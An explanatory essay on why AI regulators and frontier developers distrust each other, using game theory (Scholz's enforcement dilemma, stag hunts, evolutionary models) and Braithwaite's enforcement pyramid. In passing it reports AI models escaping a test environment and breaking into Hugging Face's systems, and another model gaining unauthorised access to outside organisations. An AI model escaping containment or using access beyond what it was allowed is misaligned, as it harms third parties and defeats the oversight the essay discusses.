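# Keeping regulators and AI developers cooperating when each distrusts the other

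## Why regulators and AI developers distrust each other

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) get most of their information about it from the companies that build it. A developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) knows how its models behaved in testing, which faults its staff found and how far along the next model is. Officials learn only some of this, usually later and often only because the developer chose to tell them. Both sides gain when information flows freely, but each can also exploit the other. A developer can take advantage of a lenient regulator to hide problems, and a regulator can punish a candid developer for what it disclosed. Researchers have studied this problem for decades among inspectors of coal mines, nursing homes and polluting factories, and game theorists have modeled it formally.

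### The parties in December 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, gained the power to demand documents from AI developers, evaluate their models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers' duties under the EU's AI Act had already applied for a year, but the office could not enforce them until then. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff at the time, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

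*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how US states are filling a gap that Congress has left. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue those that break the law. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which gives the state's Department of Financial Services an oversight role.

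The federal government relies on a voluntary review. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may give agencies up to 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency among the agencies that designed the review. The Commerce Department also has a small testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

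Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023 to study the risks of advanced models, but did not regulate their development. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed British policy. The institute therefore works with developers by agreement.

These bodies deal with very few companies, most often OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts only three to six American firms at the frontier where catastrophic risks arise. Europe has Mistral, which is smaller, and China has several strong developers, including Moonshot. The AI Office therefore spends most of its effort on foreign companies, which adds a national grievance to the ordinary friction of regulation. Help Net Security's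 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) described relations between the Commission and the large American developers as "already tense" before enforcement began.

### What each side fears

Regulators fear that developers will hide information from them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

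More access would only partly solve the problem. Bank supervisors may read internal documents and question staff, but they still rely on the bank to select and summarise the material because there is too much to read. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats this reliance as a permanent weakness of oversight, and AI regulators start from a worse position than bank supervisors. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter to EU leaders which argued that the most demanding duties under the AI Act rest on developers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for instance about computing power and test results. Until someone can check, an honest safety report and a misleading one may look alike, so a careful official has some reason to discount both, and the honest developer gets little credit for its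 honesty.

Developers' most obvious fear is punishment. A company that describes a fault in detail gives authorities evidence they could use against it. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies that join the American voluntary review may face "more probing questions" about their models' architecture, training data and adversarial testing. What a company tells one authority may also reach another. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to confirm that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Law firms earn money from this kind of caution, but developers pay for the advice and presumably follow some of it, so they disclose less.

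Another worry is that government files on how the most capable models work, and where they are weak, would attract spies and criminals. The Congressional Research Service raised this risk about the American scheme. Even if a developer guards its secrets well, they could leak from an agency with poor security.

Finally, developers fear that the government will use oversight for political ends, and recent events in Washington have given them grounds for this. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework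 in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it had not released the text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the executive order rules out mandatory licensing. The administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced hacking abilities. Democrats may also put pressure on developers. After they won both houses of Congress in November, WilmerHale predicted hearings and subpoenas that could cover not only safety but also companies' financial ties with the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom.

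An official who wants only to prevent accidents and an executive who wants only to build safe models could still distrust each other, because neither can see the other's motives and both have heard of cases that went badly.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists illustrate this kind of trap with the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both serve longer than if they had both stayed silent. This can happen even if neither is stupid or malicious, because each is reasoning correctly given that they cannot rely on the other. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperation" and informing "defection".

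A regulator and a developer can each have an incentive not to cooperate, whatever the other does. If the regulator is lenient, giving advice and time to fix faults, the developer can save money and weeks of work by skipping a costly safety measure and reporting that all is well. If the regulator is strict, it can use what the developer discloses as evidence, so the developer does better to disclose the minimum and let its lawyers answer the regulator's letters. The regulator faces similar incentives. Strict enforcement against an open developer brings easy penalties and public credit, while leniency toward an evasive one looks foolish. The regulator therefore drifts toward strictness and the developer toward evasion, although both would prefer a relationship in which the developer speaks freely and the regulator forgives honest mistakes.

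Regulators and developers meet repeatedly, though the story assumes a single encounter. A developer that cheats this year will face the same officials next year, and they will have less goodwill toward it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts this as an advantage of assigning the same officials to the same company for long periods, because both sides know that acting opportunistically now will make their own work harder later. Whether repetition is enough to sustain cooperation depends on what each side stands to gain by defecting and how much it cares about the future.

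### Two styles of enforcement, and why fixed rules fall short

Regulators have traditionally responded to distrust in one of two ways. In cooperative enforcement, they seek compliance through advice, negotiation and time to correct faults, while holding back penalties. In deterrence enforcement, they detect violations and punish them strictly as the law prescribes.

Used alone, a cooperative style of regulation works only with companies that mean to comply. An evasive company learns that it can delay without penalty, and its honest competitors notice that they are paying for safety while it is not. Long, friendly contact can also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The cooperative style is also vulnerable to political pressure. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* recounts how the legal scholar Susan Silbey in 1984 observed American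 agencies moving from flexible inspection towards rigid legalism because politicians and the public demanded tighter control over inspectors' discretion.

Deterrence alone has the opposite fault. It can restrain a company that calculates whether cheating is worth the risk, but it treats honest mistakes as offences, and people who expect to be punished for mistakes stop reporting them. It also focuses attention on what the rules literally require. This is a serious problem when the regulator knows less than the company, because officials cannot write rules against dangers they have not foreseen.

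Peter Wills, a legal researcher, argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that rigid rules soon become outdated or irrelevant because the technology changes so quickly. He proposes supervision instead, a method that governments developed for banks. Supervisors have the power to gather non-public information, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees, and discretion over what to do with it. Under his proposal, a statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors might begin by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

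*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* makes a second argument against relying on fixed rules, that companies can game them. The more predictable a reporting requirement is, the more easily a company can meet it on paper while ignoring its purpose. It is harder to prepare for an official who may ask for anything. The essay also points out that safety testing is now concentrated around product releases, while some of the most serious risks could arise earlier, when a developer uses an unreleased model internally.

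Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could work. The argument that AI meets those conditions rests on reasoning and on comparison with other industries, since nobody has yet supervised an AI developer in this way. Supervision has a mixed record in banking, where supervisors with wide access to large banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

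Wills concedes that supervisors may use discretion arbitrarily, defer too much to companies that could one day hire them at higher salaries, and become a target for hackers. Developers fear the first and last of these. Supervision does much to reduce regulators' ignorance, but in doing so it can leave developers more exposed. Officials who are free to forgive an honest fault can use the same freedom to punish a company that has fallen out of favour, whereas fixed rules at least let a developer know what to expect. Anyone arguing for discretion therefore also needs to explain how officials should use it and how a developer could tell that they were using it fairly.

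### Responsive regulation and its borrowed evidence

The best-known account comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, who studied safety enforcement in coal mines in the 1980s and argued in *To Punish or Persuade* (1985) that inspectors needed both punishment and persuasion. Braithwaite and the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres developed this idea into a general theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, then move up or down a pyramid of increasingly tough responses depending on how the company behaves. The book came out when one camp wanted drastic deregulation and another wanted stricter enforcement, and it offered something to both. Braithwaite, quoted in Regulatory Frontlines, later attributed its appeal to evidence that "sometimes punishment works and sometimes it backfires", and that the same is true of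 persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted citizens' groups to take part, because a regulator and a company that learn to cooperate may begin to collude.

Researchers still disagree about how well the theory works in practice. Braithwaite cites several studies as evidence that it is effective, while Regulatory Frontlines describes its success across different fields as unclear. Almost none of the evidence concerns AI. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach before then as "very cooperative". A record of little more than three months cannot show whether firmness or patience produces safer models. By contrast, researchers studying mines, nursing homes and polluting plants have decades of inspections to draw on, and enough sites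 to compare the results of different treatment.

Those industries differ from AI in ways that affect which lessons carry over, most obviously in the number of firms. A nursing-home regulator oversees thousands of homes and can close a bad one without much effect on the rest. There are only a handful of AI developers, so each enforcement decision is a major political event, and there will always be too few cases for statistics to settle much. Having so few firms does make close supervision practical. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* reports that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A government could staff AI oversight on that scale. The companies would also come to know their supervisors very well, which would make both cooperation and regulatory capture easier.

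There is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe, so a regulator and a developer may disagree in good faith about whether a violation has occurred. By contrast, a mine inspector can measure methane, and the danger it poses does not change from one visit to the next. Nuclear regulators estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core, and bank supervisors estimate how much a bank could lose in a bad spell. AI also changes faster than other regulated industries, so a grace period that suits a factory could outlast the model it concerns.

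Some harms from AI may be irreversible, which is the greatest limit on what its regulators can borrow from industries such as mining. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall every copy. If an uncontrolled model caused a catastrophe, there might be no chance to correct the policy that allowed it. Mine disasters kill people, but the industry survives them and its inspectors can learn from them. Responsive regulation relies on that kind of learning, because the regulator extends trust, sees what the company does with it, and adjusts. This seems a reasonable way to treat a late report or a thin safety document, but it is much harder to defend when a company's first betrayal of trust could cause a catastrophe that leaves no chance to adjust.

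## Testing whether cooperation can pay for both sides

Under responsive regulation, each side keeps adjusting to the other's conduct, but neither will do this for long unless it gains more from the relationship than from cheating. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz worked out when this condition holds for a polluting firm and the agency that inspects it. He assumed that the firm cares only about its costs, because he wanted to know whether cooperation could survive without civic duty. Some managers do obey the law out of duty, but Scholz doubted that this alone could explain how much firms comply.

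### The enforcement dilemma

Each round of Scholz's game might last a year. The firm either complies or evades, and the agency chooses either cooperative or deterrence enforcement, each without knowing what the other has done. The table gives the firm's yearly cost and the pollution the agency prevents.

| | Agency cooperates | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Mutual cooperation: firm pays $2 million (r), agency prevents 100 tons | Harassment: firm pays $4 million (s), agency prevents 125 tons |
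| **Firm evades** | Opportunism: firm pays $1 million (t), agency prevents 50 tons | Legal battle: firm pays $3 million (p), agency prevents 75 tons |

The figures for mutual cooperation and for the legal battle are loosely based on two California cases. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber (a device for cleaning exhaust gas) would have, at much lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, delaying its own modernisation, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it badly. Scholz made up the other two outcomes. In one, a firm misleads a lenient agency about how far it has cut emissions. In the other, a firm pays to develop a cleaner process and the agency then insists on the scrubber as well.

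The letters are standard in game theory. The firm gets the reward (r = −2) when both sides cooperate and the temptation payoff (t = −1) when it evades a lenient agency. It gets the punishment payoff (p = −3) when it evades a strict agency and the "sucker" payoff (s = −4) when it complies and the agency is strict anyway. The values are negative because they are costs.

In any single round, evading saves the firm $1 million whichever style the agency chooses, and strict enforcement prevents 25 more tons of pollution whatever the firm does. Both therefore end up in the legal battle, although mutual cooperation would have cost the firm $1 million less and prevented another 25 tons.

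### When compliance becomes the cheaper choice

Suppose the game repeats and the agency plays tit-for-tat. It cooperates in the first round, then is lenient if the firm complied in the previous round and strict if the firm evaded. The firm has to weigh what it saves by evading now against how the agency will treat it in the next round.

The discount parameter, w, determines how much the future matters. Scholz calculates it by multiplying the value of next year's money relative to this year's by the chance that there will be another round. If w is 0.8, a cost of $1 million next year counts as much as $800,000 today, and the same cost in two years counts as much as $640,000 today.

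The firm has three main options against a tit-for-tat agency:

- If it always complies, it gets r in every round, worth r/(1 − w) in total.
- If it always evades, it gets t once and p from then on, worth t + wp/(1 − w).
- If it alternates between evading and complying, it gets t, then s, then t again, worth (t + ws)/(1 − w²).

Comparing the first option with the third gives the first part of Scholz's condition. The firm gains t − r by evading now. Next round it complies but meets a strict agency, so it loses r − s. Steady compliance is better if the discounted loss exceeds the gain, so w must be greater than (t − r)/(r − s).

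The second part concerns a firm that evaded last time and now faces a strict agency. To win back lenient treatment, it must comply for a round and accept s instead of p. The most it can gain in the next round is t instead of p. Evading forever is therefore worse than making peace if w is greater than (p − s)/(t − p). Comparing the remaining options yields no stricter requirement, so the full condition is:

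w > the larger of (t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p)

With the payoffs in the table, both fractions equal 1/2, so the firm should cooperate if w is above 0.5. Financial experts at the time put the cost of capital for an average industrial company at 18 to 20 percent, and a cost of 20 percent gives a w of about 0.8. At that value, permanent compliance costs the firm $10 million in today's money, permanent evasion costs $13 million, and alternating between the two costs about $11.7 million. A firm with a w of 0.4 would do better to evade, because evading would cost $3 million in total and complying would cost $3.3 million.

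The agency is also tempted, because it could prevent more pollution by cracking down on a compliant firm. Applying the same formula to its tonnages gives the same threshold, 0.5.

Scholz took tit-for-tat from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had run computer tournaments between strategies submitted by game theorists. Tit-for-tat did well against a wide range of opponents. An agency that follows it is never the first to stop cooperating, responds at once to evasion and forgives as soon as the firm complies. The rule is simple enough for a firm to recognise, though it depends on each side reading the other's last move correctly.

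### What a regulator can change

In Scholz's second set of figures, the firm's four costs run from $9,000 to $10,000 and the threshold starts at 0.67. If the agency lets cooperative firms use cheaper methods that cut their costs by 10 percent, the threshold falls to 0.23. Giving cooperative firms lighter sanctions has a similar effect, lowering the threshold to 0.24 in his example. The threshold falls because the agency treats cooperative firms better than evasive ones, so a penalty that falls equally on both does not change it. AI regulators can impose very large fines, but these will do little for cooperation if a developer that reports a fault expects to pay about as much as one that conceals it.

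But demanding more from firms that already cooperate raises the threshold. In the same example, an extra $150 in compliance costs raises it from 0.67 to 0.92, so only a very patient firm would still cooperate.

An agency can drift into this mistake. Scholz imagines one that oversees 100 firms with a budget of $100 for each. At first it plans to spend only $80 on each cooperative firm. As firms begin to cooperate, it spends the savings on tougher enforcement against all of them. Once every firm cooperates, each faces $100 of enforcement, the same as if none had. No firm can escape by evading alone, because the agency could then turn its spare resources on that firm.

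But the firms could resist together, and this would be easier for a handful of AI developers than for 100 factories. Scholz also points out that a well-organised industry can exploit its regulator by jointly offering to cooperate at a lower standard. A specialised agency may accept because it would otherwise have to fight every company at once.

### How the sums could change for an AI developer

Changing the costs in Scholz's table one at a time illustrates how easily cooperation could fail, but it does not produce an estimate for any AI company because the costs are those of a polluter.

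Scholz treated another round between the firm and the agency as almost certain, since both would still exist next year. A lower chance of another round reduces w, the weight the firm puts on the next round's payoff. If the cost of capital alone gives a w of 0.8, a 60 percent chance of another round lowers it to 0.48, and the firm should evade. The tipping point is a 62.5 percent chance, where w is 0.5.

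An AI developer might doubt that there will be another round because it expects a new government to abolish the regulator, or because it could run out of money. It might also expect AI to improve so quickly that today's rules and regulators will no longer matter in a few years. Few polluters have had reason to think that way. Scholz notes that a firm that expects cooperation to stop benefiting it at some future time will stop cooperating before then.

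The temptation to evade could also be stronger than in Scholz's table. Suppose evading a lenient regulator costs the firm $0.5 million instead of $1 million. The threshold rises to 0.75, which a firm with a w of 0.8 only narrowly clears. That firm would need to be about 94 percent sure of another round to keep cooperating. A race to release models could have this effect, because a developer that skips a month of testing may save the cost of the tests and also win customers. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, doubt that even relatively safety-minded developers will strike the best balance between safety and speed under such competition.

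Delay has a similar effect. If safety testing holds up a launch and adds $0.5 million to the cost of complying, whether the regulator is lenient or strict, the threshold again rises to 0.75. A regulator that answers quickly therefore makes cooperation more likely, even if it asks for the same tests.

Slow detection lowers w. Scholz represents an agency's uncertainty about a firm's behaviour as a longer round, because the firm benefits from evasion until the agency finds out. If a round lasts two years instead of one, w falls from 0.8 to 0.64, which still clears the original threshold of 0.5 but not a threshold of 0.75.

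AI regulators have an advantage here because they oversee few companies. In the early 1980s the American workplace safety agency, known for strictness, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites. California's milk and dairy inspectors, known for being cooperative, had 63 sites each. The AI Office's unit for advanced models, which had 36 staff in August, oversees only a handful of companies. If officials could learn within six months whether a developer had kept its word, w per round would rise to about 0.89. Close supervision could offset some of the pressure from racing, provided that officials understand what they are inspecting.

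A stock-market listing could make a developer more or less likely to cooperate. Cheaper capital raises w, the weight a firm gives to future payoffs, and Scholz predicted that more firms would cooperate when capital was cheap. But shareholders who react badly to a late release would make delay more costly. How a developer compares with its competitors may matter more than who owns it. Scholz cites his own work with Syng Rhee, which found that firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law, and he expected firms close to bankruptcy to care little about future treatment. If AI developers behave similarly, a regulator should worry most about a company that is losing ground, even if the leader has the more dangerous model.

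### Guessed payoffs and divided regulators

Scholz's figures are hypothetical, and he left measuring real payoffs for later work. This is a serious limitation, since changing one cell by half a million dollars raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. The model is better for working out whether a policy encourages or discourages cooperation than for predicting whether a particular company will cooperate.

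The model also treats the regulator as a single agency with one aim. Courts, prosecutors and politicians affect the game only by changing the payoffs. Lax prosecutors, for example, lower the expected penalty for evasion. Scholz shows that political pressure alone could end cooperation. If the support an agency wins by being lenient is worth more to it than 25 tons of pollution, it will be lenient whatever the firm does, and the firm will evade every time. Scholz considers this the enforcement equivalent of capture. Pressure from campaigners can instead make an agency strict with everyone, which leaves firms no reason to comply beyond the minimum.

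AI developers deal with several authorities at once, including both federal and state bodies in the United States. Tit-for-tat requires whoever receives cooperation to return it. A developer that cooperates with one authority and is punished by another has received the sucker payoff, even if each authority thinks it acted consistently. Officials who want to use the strategy would first have to agree on what counts as cooperation and who may punish.

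### Telling temptation from fear

Since outsiders do not know a developer's payoffs, they may also mistake the kind of problem they face. In a prisoner's dilemma, the firm would rather evade even if it were certain that the regulator would be lenient. But some developers may prefer to comply if they can count on fair treatment, because their managers fear a catastrophe or expect to lose customers if a hidden fault came to light. If the regulator also has no wish to exploit an honest company, only suspicion prevents the two from cooperating.

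Game theorists call this situation an assurance game or a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but alone each can catch only a hare. Both would prefer the stag, yet a hunter who doubts the other will hunt hares instead.

Scholz's table becomes a stag hunt for the firm if evading a lenient agency costs it $2.5 million instead of $1 million. Complying is then cheaper if the agency is lenient, at $2 million, but evading is still cheaper if the agency is strict. In a single round, the firm should comply only if it thinks the chance of leniency is above two-thirds. If harassment would cost it $5 million instead of $4 million, that chance must be above 80 percent. The more harshly a regulator treats candid companies, the more they need to trust it before complying is worthwhile.

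The two problems need different remedies. To reduce temptation, a regulator has to change the developer's incentives by detecting evasion sooner, making compliance cheaper, or increasing the difference in how it treats honest and evasive firms. Reassuring a tempted developer would only make it easier for the developer to cheat. A fearful developer needs evidence of what the regulator intends, or limits on the damage the regulator could do with what it learns, because a crackdown would confirm its fears. Most developers are probably both tempted and fearful to some degree, and the balance may differ between a company's safety staff and its sales staff.

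The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied what states can do when they do not know whether their opponent is trustworthy. One of his examples was Mikhail Gorbachev's effort to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. His article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) concludes that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A risky gesture is then evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy player would be less likely to make it.

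*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out and tests a later version of Kydd's model. Each player is either benign, with stag-hunt preferences, or hostile, with prisoner's dilemma preferences. A player's "trust" is the probability it assigns to the other being benign. They play two rounds, and the stakes in the first determine how much each learns about the other. If those stakes are very small, hostile players cooperate too, so that they can exploit their partner when more is at stake. If they are very large, even benign players dare not cooperate. Kydd argued that however little the players trust each other at the start, there is a range of stakes small enough for benign players to risk cooperating but large enough that hostile players will cheat.

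Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, to play for small sums of money. Kydd's mechanism worked, though less well than the theory predicted. When the first-round stakes were a fifth of those in the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. When the first-round stakes were twice those in the second, benign players made nearly 85 percent of the cooperative moves, but fewer of them took the risk of cooperating. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Even so, when initial trust was low, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time.

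A regulator and a developer have lawyers, years of contact and much more at stake than students playing for a dollar, so the percentages will not apply to them. The experiment still suggests that two well-meaning parties can remain stuck even when a suitable gesture is available. A regulator that wants to test a developer's intentions should ask for something that a company planning to evade regulation would hate to give up, but that would not ruin an honest company if the regulator abused it.

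Better inspection can also help. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. In such a game, a state will prefer to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival is doing the same, so inspections could be far from perfect and still work. The same reasoning applies to a developer and a regulator if fear is what divides them. But if a state would rather win the race than see both sides stop, or a developer would rather evade than comply, imperfect inspection gives it a chance to cheat.

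### Models of users, developers and regulators

More recently, researchers have modelled AI regulation with evolutionary game theory. In their models, members of a population copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread even if nobody is fully rational or well informed.

Alalawi and colleagues model three groups: users, who decide whether to adopt AI; developers, who decide whether to make it safe; and regulators, who decide whether to enforce the rules. In their basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Since enforcement costs money, a regulator always does better by not enforcing, and a heavier penalty for developers does not change that. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety. Users keep adopting AI unless unsafe AI does them net harm.

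In this model, a developer gains from safety only if the expected penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. The expected penalty is the nominal penalty multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and by the share of regulators who enforce. With a nominal penalty of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, more than a third of regulators must enforce even if every user adopts.

Alalawi and colleagues modelled two ways of getting regulators to do their job. Rewarding them for catching unsafe developers worked only partly. In some simulations it led to a cycle in which regulators enforced the rules, developers became safe, regulators had nobody left to catch and stopped enforcing, and unsafe development returned. Results were better when users could see a regulator's record and adopted AI only if the record was good, so that regulators who cut corners lost their funding. Safe development spread when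 enforcement cost 0.5, against funding of 4, but not when it cost 5. Testing the most advanced models takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power, so high enforcement costs are a realistic worry.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, come closer to Scholz by having users and developers meet repeatedly. Some users play tit-for-tat, checking the product each time and dropping it if it proves unsafe. Others check less often once a developer has behaved well for several rounds. In the long run the model settles into one of three states: users reject unsafe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. The third occurs only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do it at least occasionally.

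Losing customers can discipline a developer more than a fine does. In one set of simulations, a safe developer earned 3.5 per round, while an unsafe one whose users checked on it made only one sale in ten rounds and averaged about 0.4 per round. When checking cost little, developers became safe even though the fine was only a fifth of the cost of safety. When checking cost more, users checked less as soon as developers behaved well, and periods of unsafe development followed. At the highest checking cost, developers exploited users who had stopped checking, and those users then abandoned AI.

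Journalists could do some of the checking. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models coverage that damages the reputation of careless developers. In the model, such coverage can help safe development spread without government oversight, but not if the coverage is unreliable or if safety or access to the news costs too much. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models the drug industry, adds a reason to act early. Once firms have almost abandoned compliance, restoring it within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have. The paper suggests that the same may apply to AI.

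*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) gave the three roles to language models instead of simulated imitators. Agents built on GPT-4o and Mistral Large were more distrustful and more inclined to defect than the theory predicted. Letting users base their trust on the regulator's record had helped in the earlier model, but here it sometimes made outcomes worse. GPT-4o was more optimistic than Mistral Large, so the results may depend as much on the choice of language model as on the rules of the game.

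Evolutionary models leave out much that matters to regulators. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between developers, or the rivalry between regulatory blocs that might compete to attract them. They simulated up to 100 developers copying one another, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, criticises existing models for neglecting the social context of AI development, and lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question.

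A further weakness of the models by Alalawi and colleagues and by Bashir and colleagues is that developers may be tempted to cheat but never have to fear that the regulator will punish them for being honest. In Scholz's game, by contrast, a regulator can exploit a firm that has complied. Alalawi and colleagues allow a regulator only to enforce the rules or neglect them, and enforcement never leaves a compliant developer worse off. Bashir and colleagues represent the regulator only as a fixed penalty for unsafe products.

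## Building a ladder of sanctions with usable middle steps

In Scholz's game the agency has two moves, leniency and strictness. Real regulators have many more, from a friendly phone call to a forced closure. Braithwaite started from a different view of motives, in which most companies obey most laws simply because they are laws. He too favoured tit-for-tat, but he thought two moves were too few.

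### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives an example with six responses, from the gentlest to the harshest:

1. Persuasion: officials explain the fault and ask the company to correct it.
2. Warning letter: officials put the fault on record and state what will follow if it continues.
3. Civil penalty: the company pays money, without a criminal conviction.
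4. Criminal penalty: prosecutors charge the company or its managers.
5. Suspension: the company must stop operating until it complies.
6. Revocation: the company loses its licence for good.

The width of each layer in Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid represents how often the regulator uses it. The regulator mostly uses persuasion, and very rarely revocation. His theory is about this shape, and he expected the measures in each layer to differ between industries.

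A regulator has trouble making its threats credible when its only sanction is catastrophic. Braithwaite's example is an agency that can take a television station off the air but can do little else. Closing a station over a minor breach would be politically impossible and morally unacceptable, so the station can safely ignore the threat unless it does something outrageous.

Suppose a developer would save €10 million by skipping a safety test, and the regulator can respond only with a ban that would cost the developer €5 billion. Even a 0.2 percent chance of a ban would cancel the saving. But if officials would never ban a popular model over one missing test, the threat has no effect. A ban is even harder to impose because it would also hurt hospitals, banks and software companies that had built the model into their products. A €30 million fine that officials would impose half the time would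 deter the developer, because it would cost €15 million on average, more than the test.

### A pyramid for the whole industry

Braithwaite's second pyramid ranks ways of regulating an entire industry. The base is self-regulation, in which companies set and police their own standards. The next level is enforced self-regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) explain in *Responsive Regulation* that each company writes its own rules, the government ratifies them, and the government enforces them if the company does not. The top two levels are command regulation, in which the government writes the rules. Punishment is discretionary at the lower of these levels and automatic at the higher. Braithwaite mentions another possible order, from self-regulation through two forms of licensing to taxes on harm.

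The threat of a tougher regime gives companies a reason to put pressure on one another. An industry association may tell its members to cooperate with a modest rule because a political backlash could bring a stricter one. Ayres and Braithwaite describe such a backlash in the United States. By 1982 the Reagan administration had let enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act fall to 27 percent of their 1977 peak, but by 1984 they were 30 percent above that peak. The workplace safety agency imposed no penalties over $100,000 in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. However, politics drove these swings, rather than any planned response to how companies had behaved.

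AI developers have already moved up this pyramid. According to the findings in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report enough. The statute turned this practice into something close to enforced self-regulation. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for not following the framework. But no official has to approve the framework first, so it lacks the public ratification that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

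Escalating against a whole industry has a drawback in Scholz's model, because a stricter regime for everyone reduces the difference between how well honest and evasive companies do. With only a handful of developers, a regulator can usually respond to the one at fault. A tougher regime for all of them makes more sense when they share a bad practice or jointly refuse to cooperate.

### Braithwaite's six postulates

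Braithwaite bases his case for mixing punishment and persuasion on six postulates about companies and regulators. They fit AI to varying degrees.

He starts from the premise that companies have mixed motives. Some comply only when it pays, most comply most of the time because it is the law, and both attitudes exist within every company. This seems to describe AI developers well, since several published safety commitments before any law required them to, while also racing to release new models.

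Braithwaite argues that when companies are thinking about profit, they will exploit a regulator that relies entirely on persuasion. The EU has had some experience of the limits of voluntary disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews story, says the AI Office sent the two companies formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. The requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Insufficient documents do not prove that either company was exploiting the regulator, but officials could not rely on goodwill alone to get better ones.

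The opposite mistake is to rely mostly on punishment, which Braithwaite expects to destroy the goodwill of people who feel responsible for safety. This is plausible for AI. Safety researchers often have to argue their case inside the company, and a regulator that treats candid disclosures as admissions of guilt would weaken their position. Enforcement of AI rules is too recent to show whether this happens.

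Braithwaite also assumes that punishment is expensive and persuasion is cheap. He remarks that a highly punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. Punishing an AI developer would be expensive because the developer can afford years of litigation. But persuasion is not cheap either when officials must understand a new model well enough to argue about its risks.

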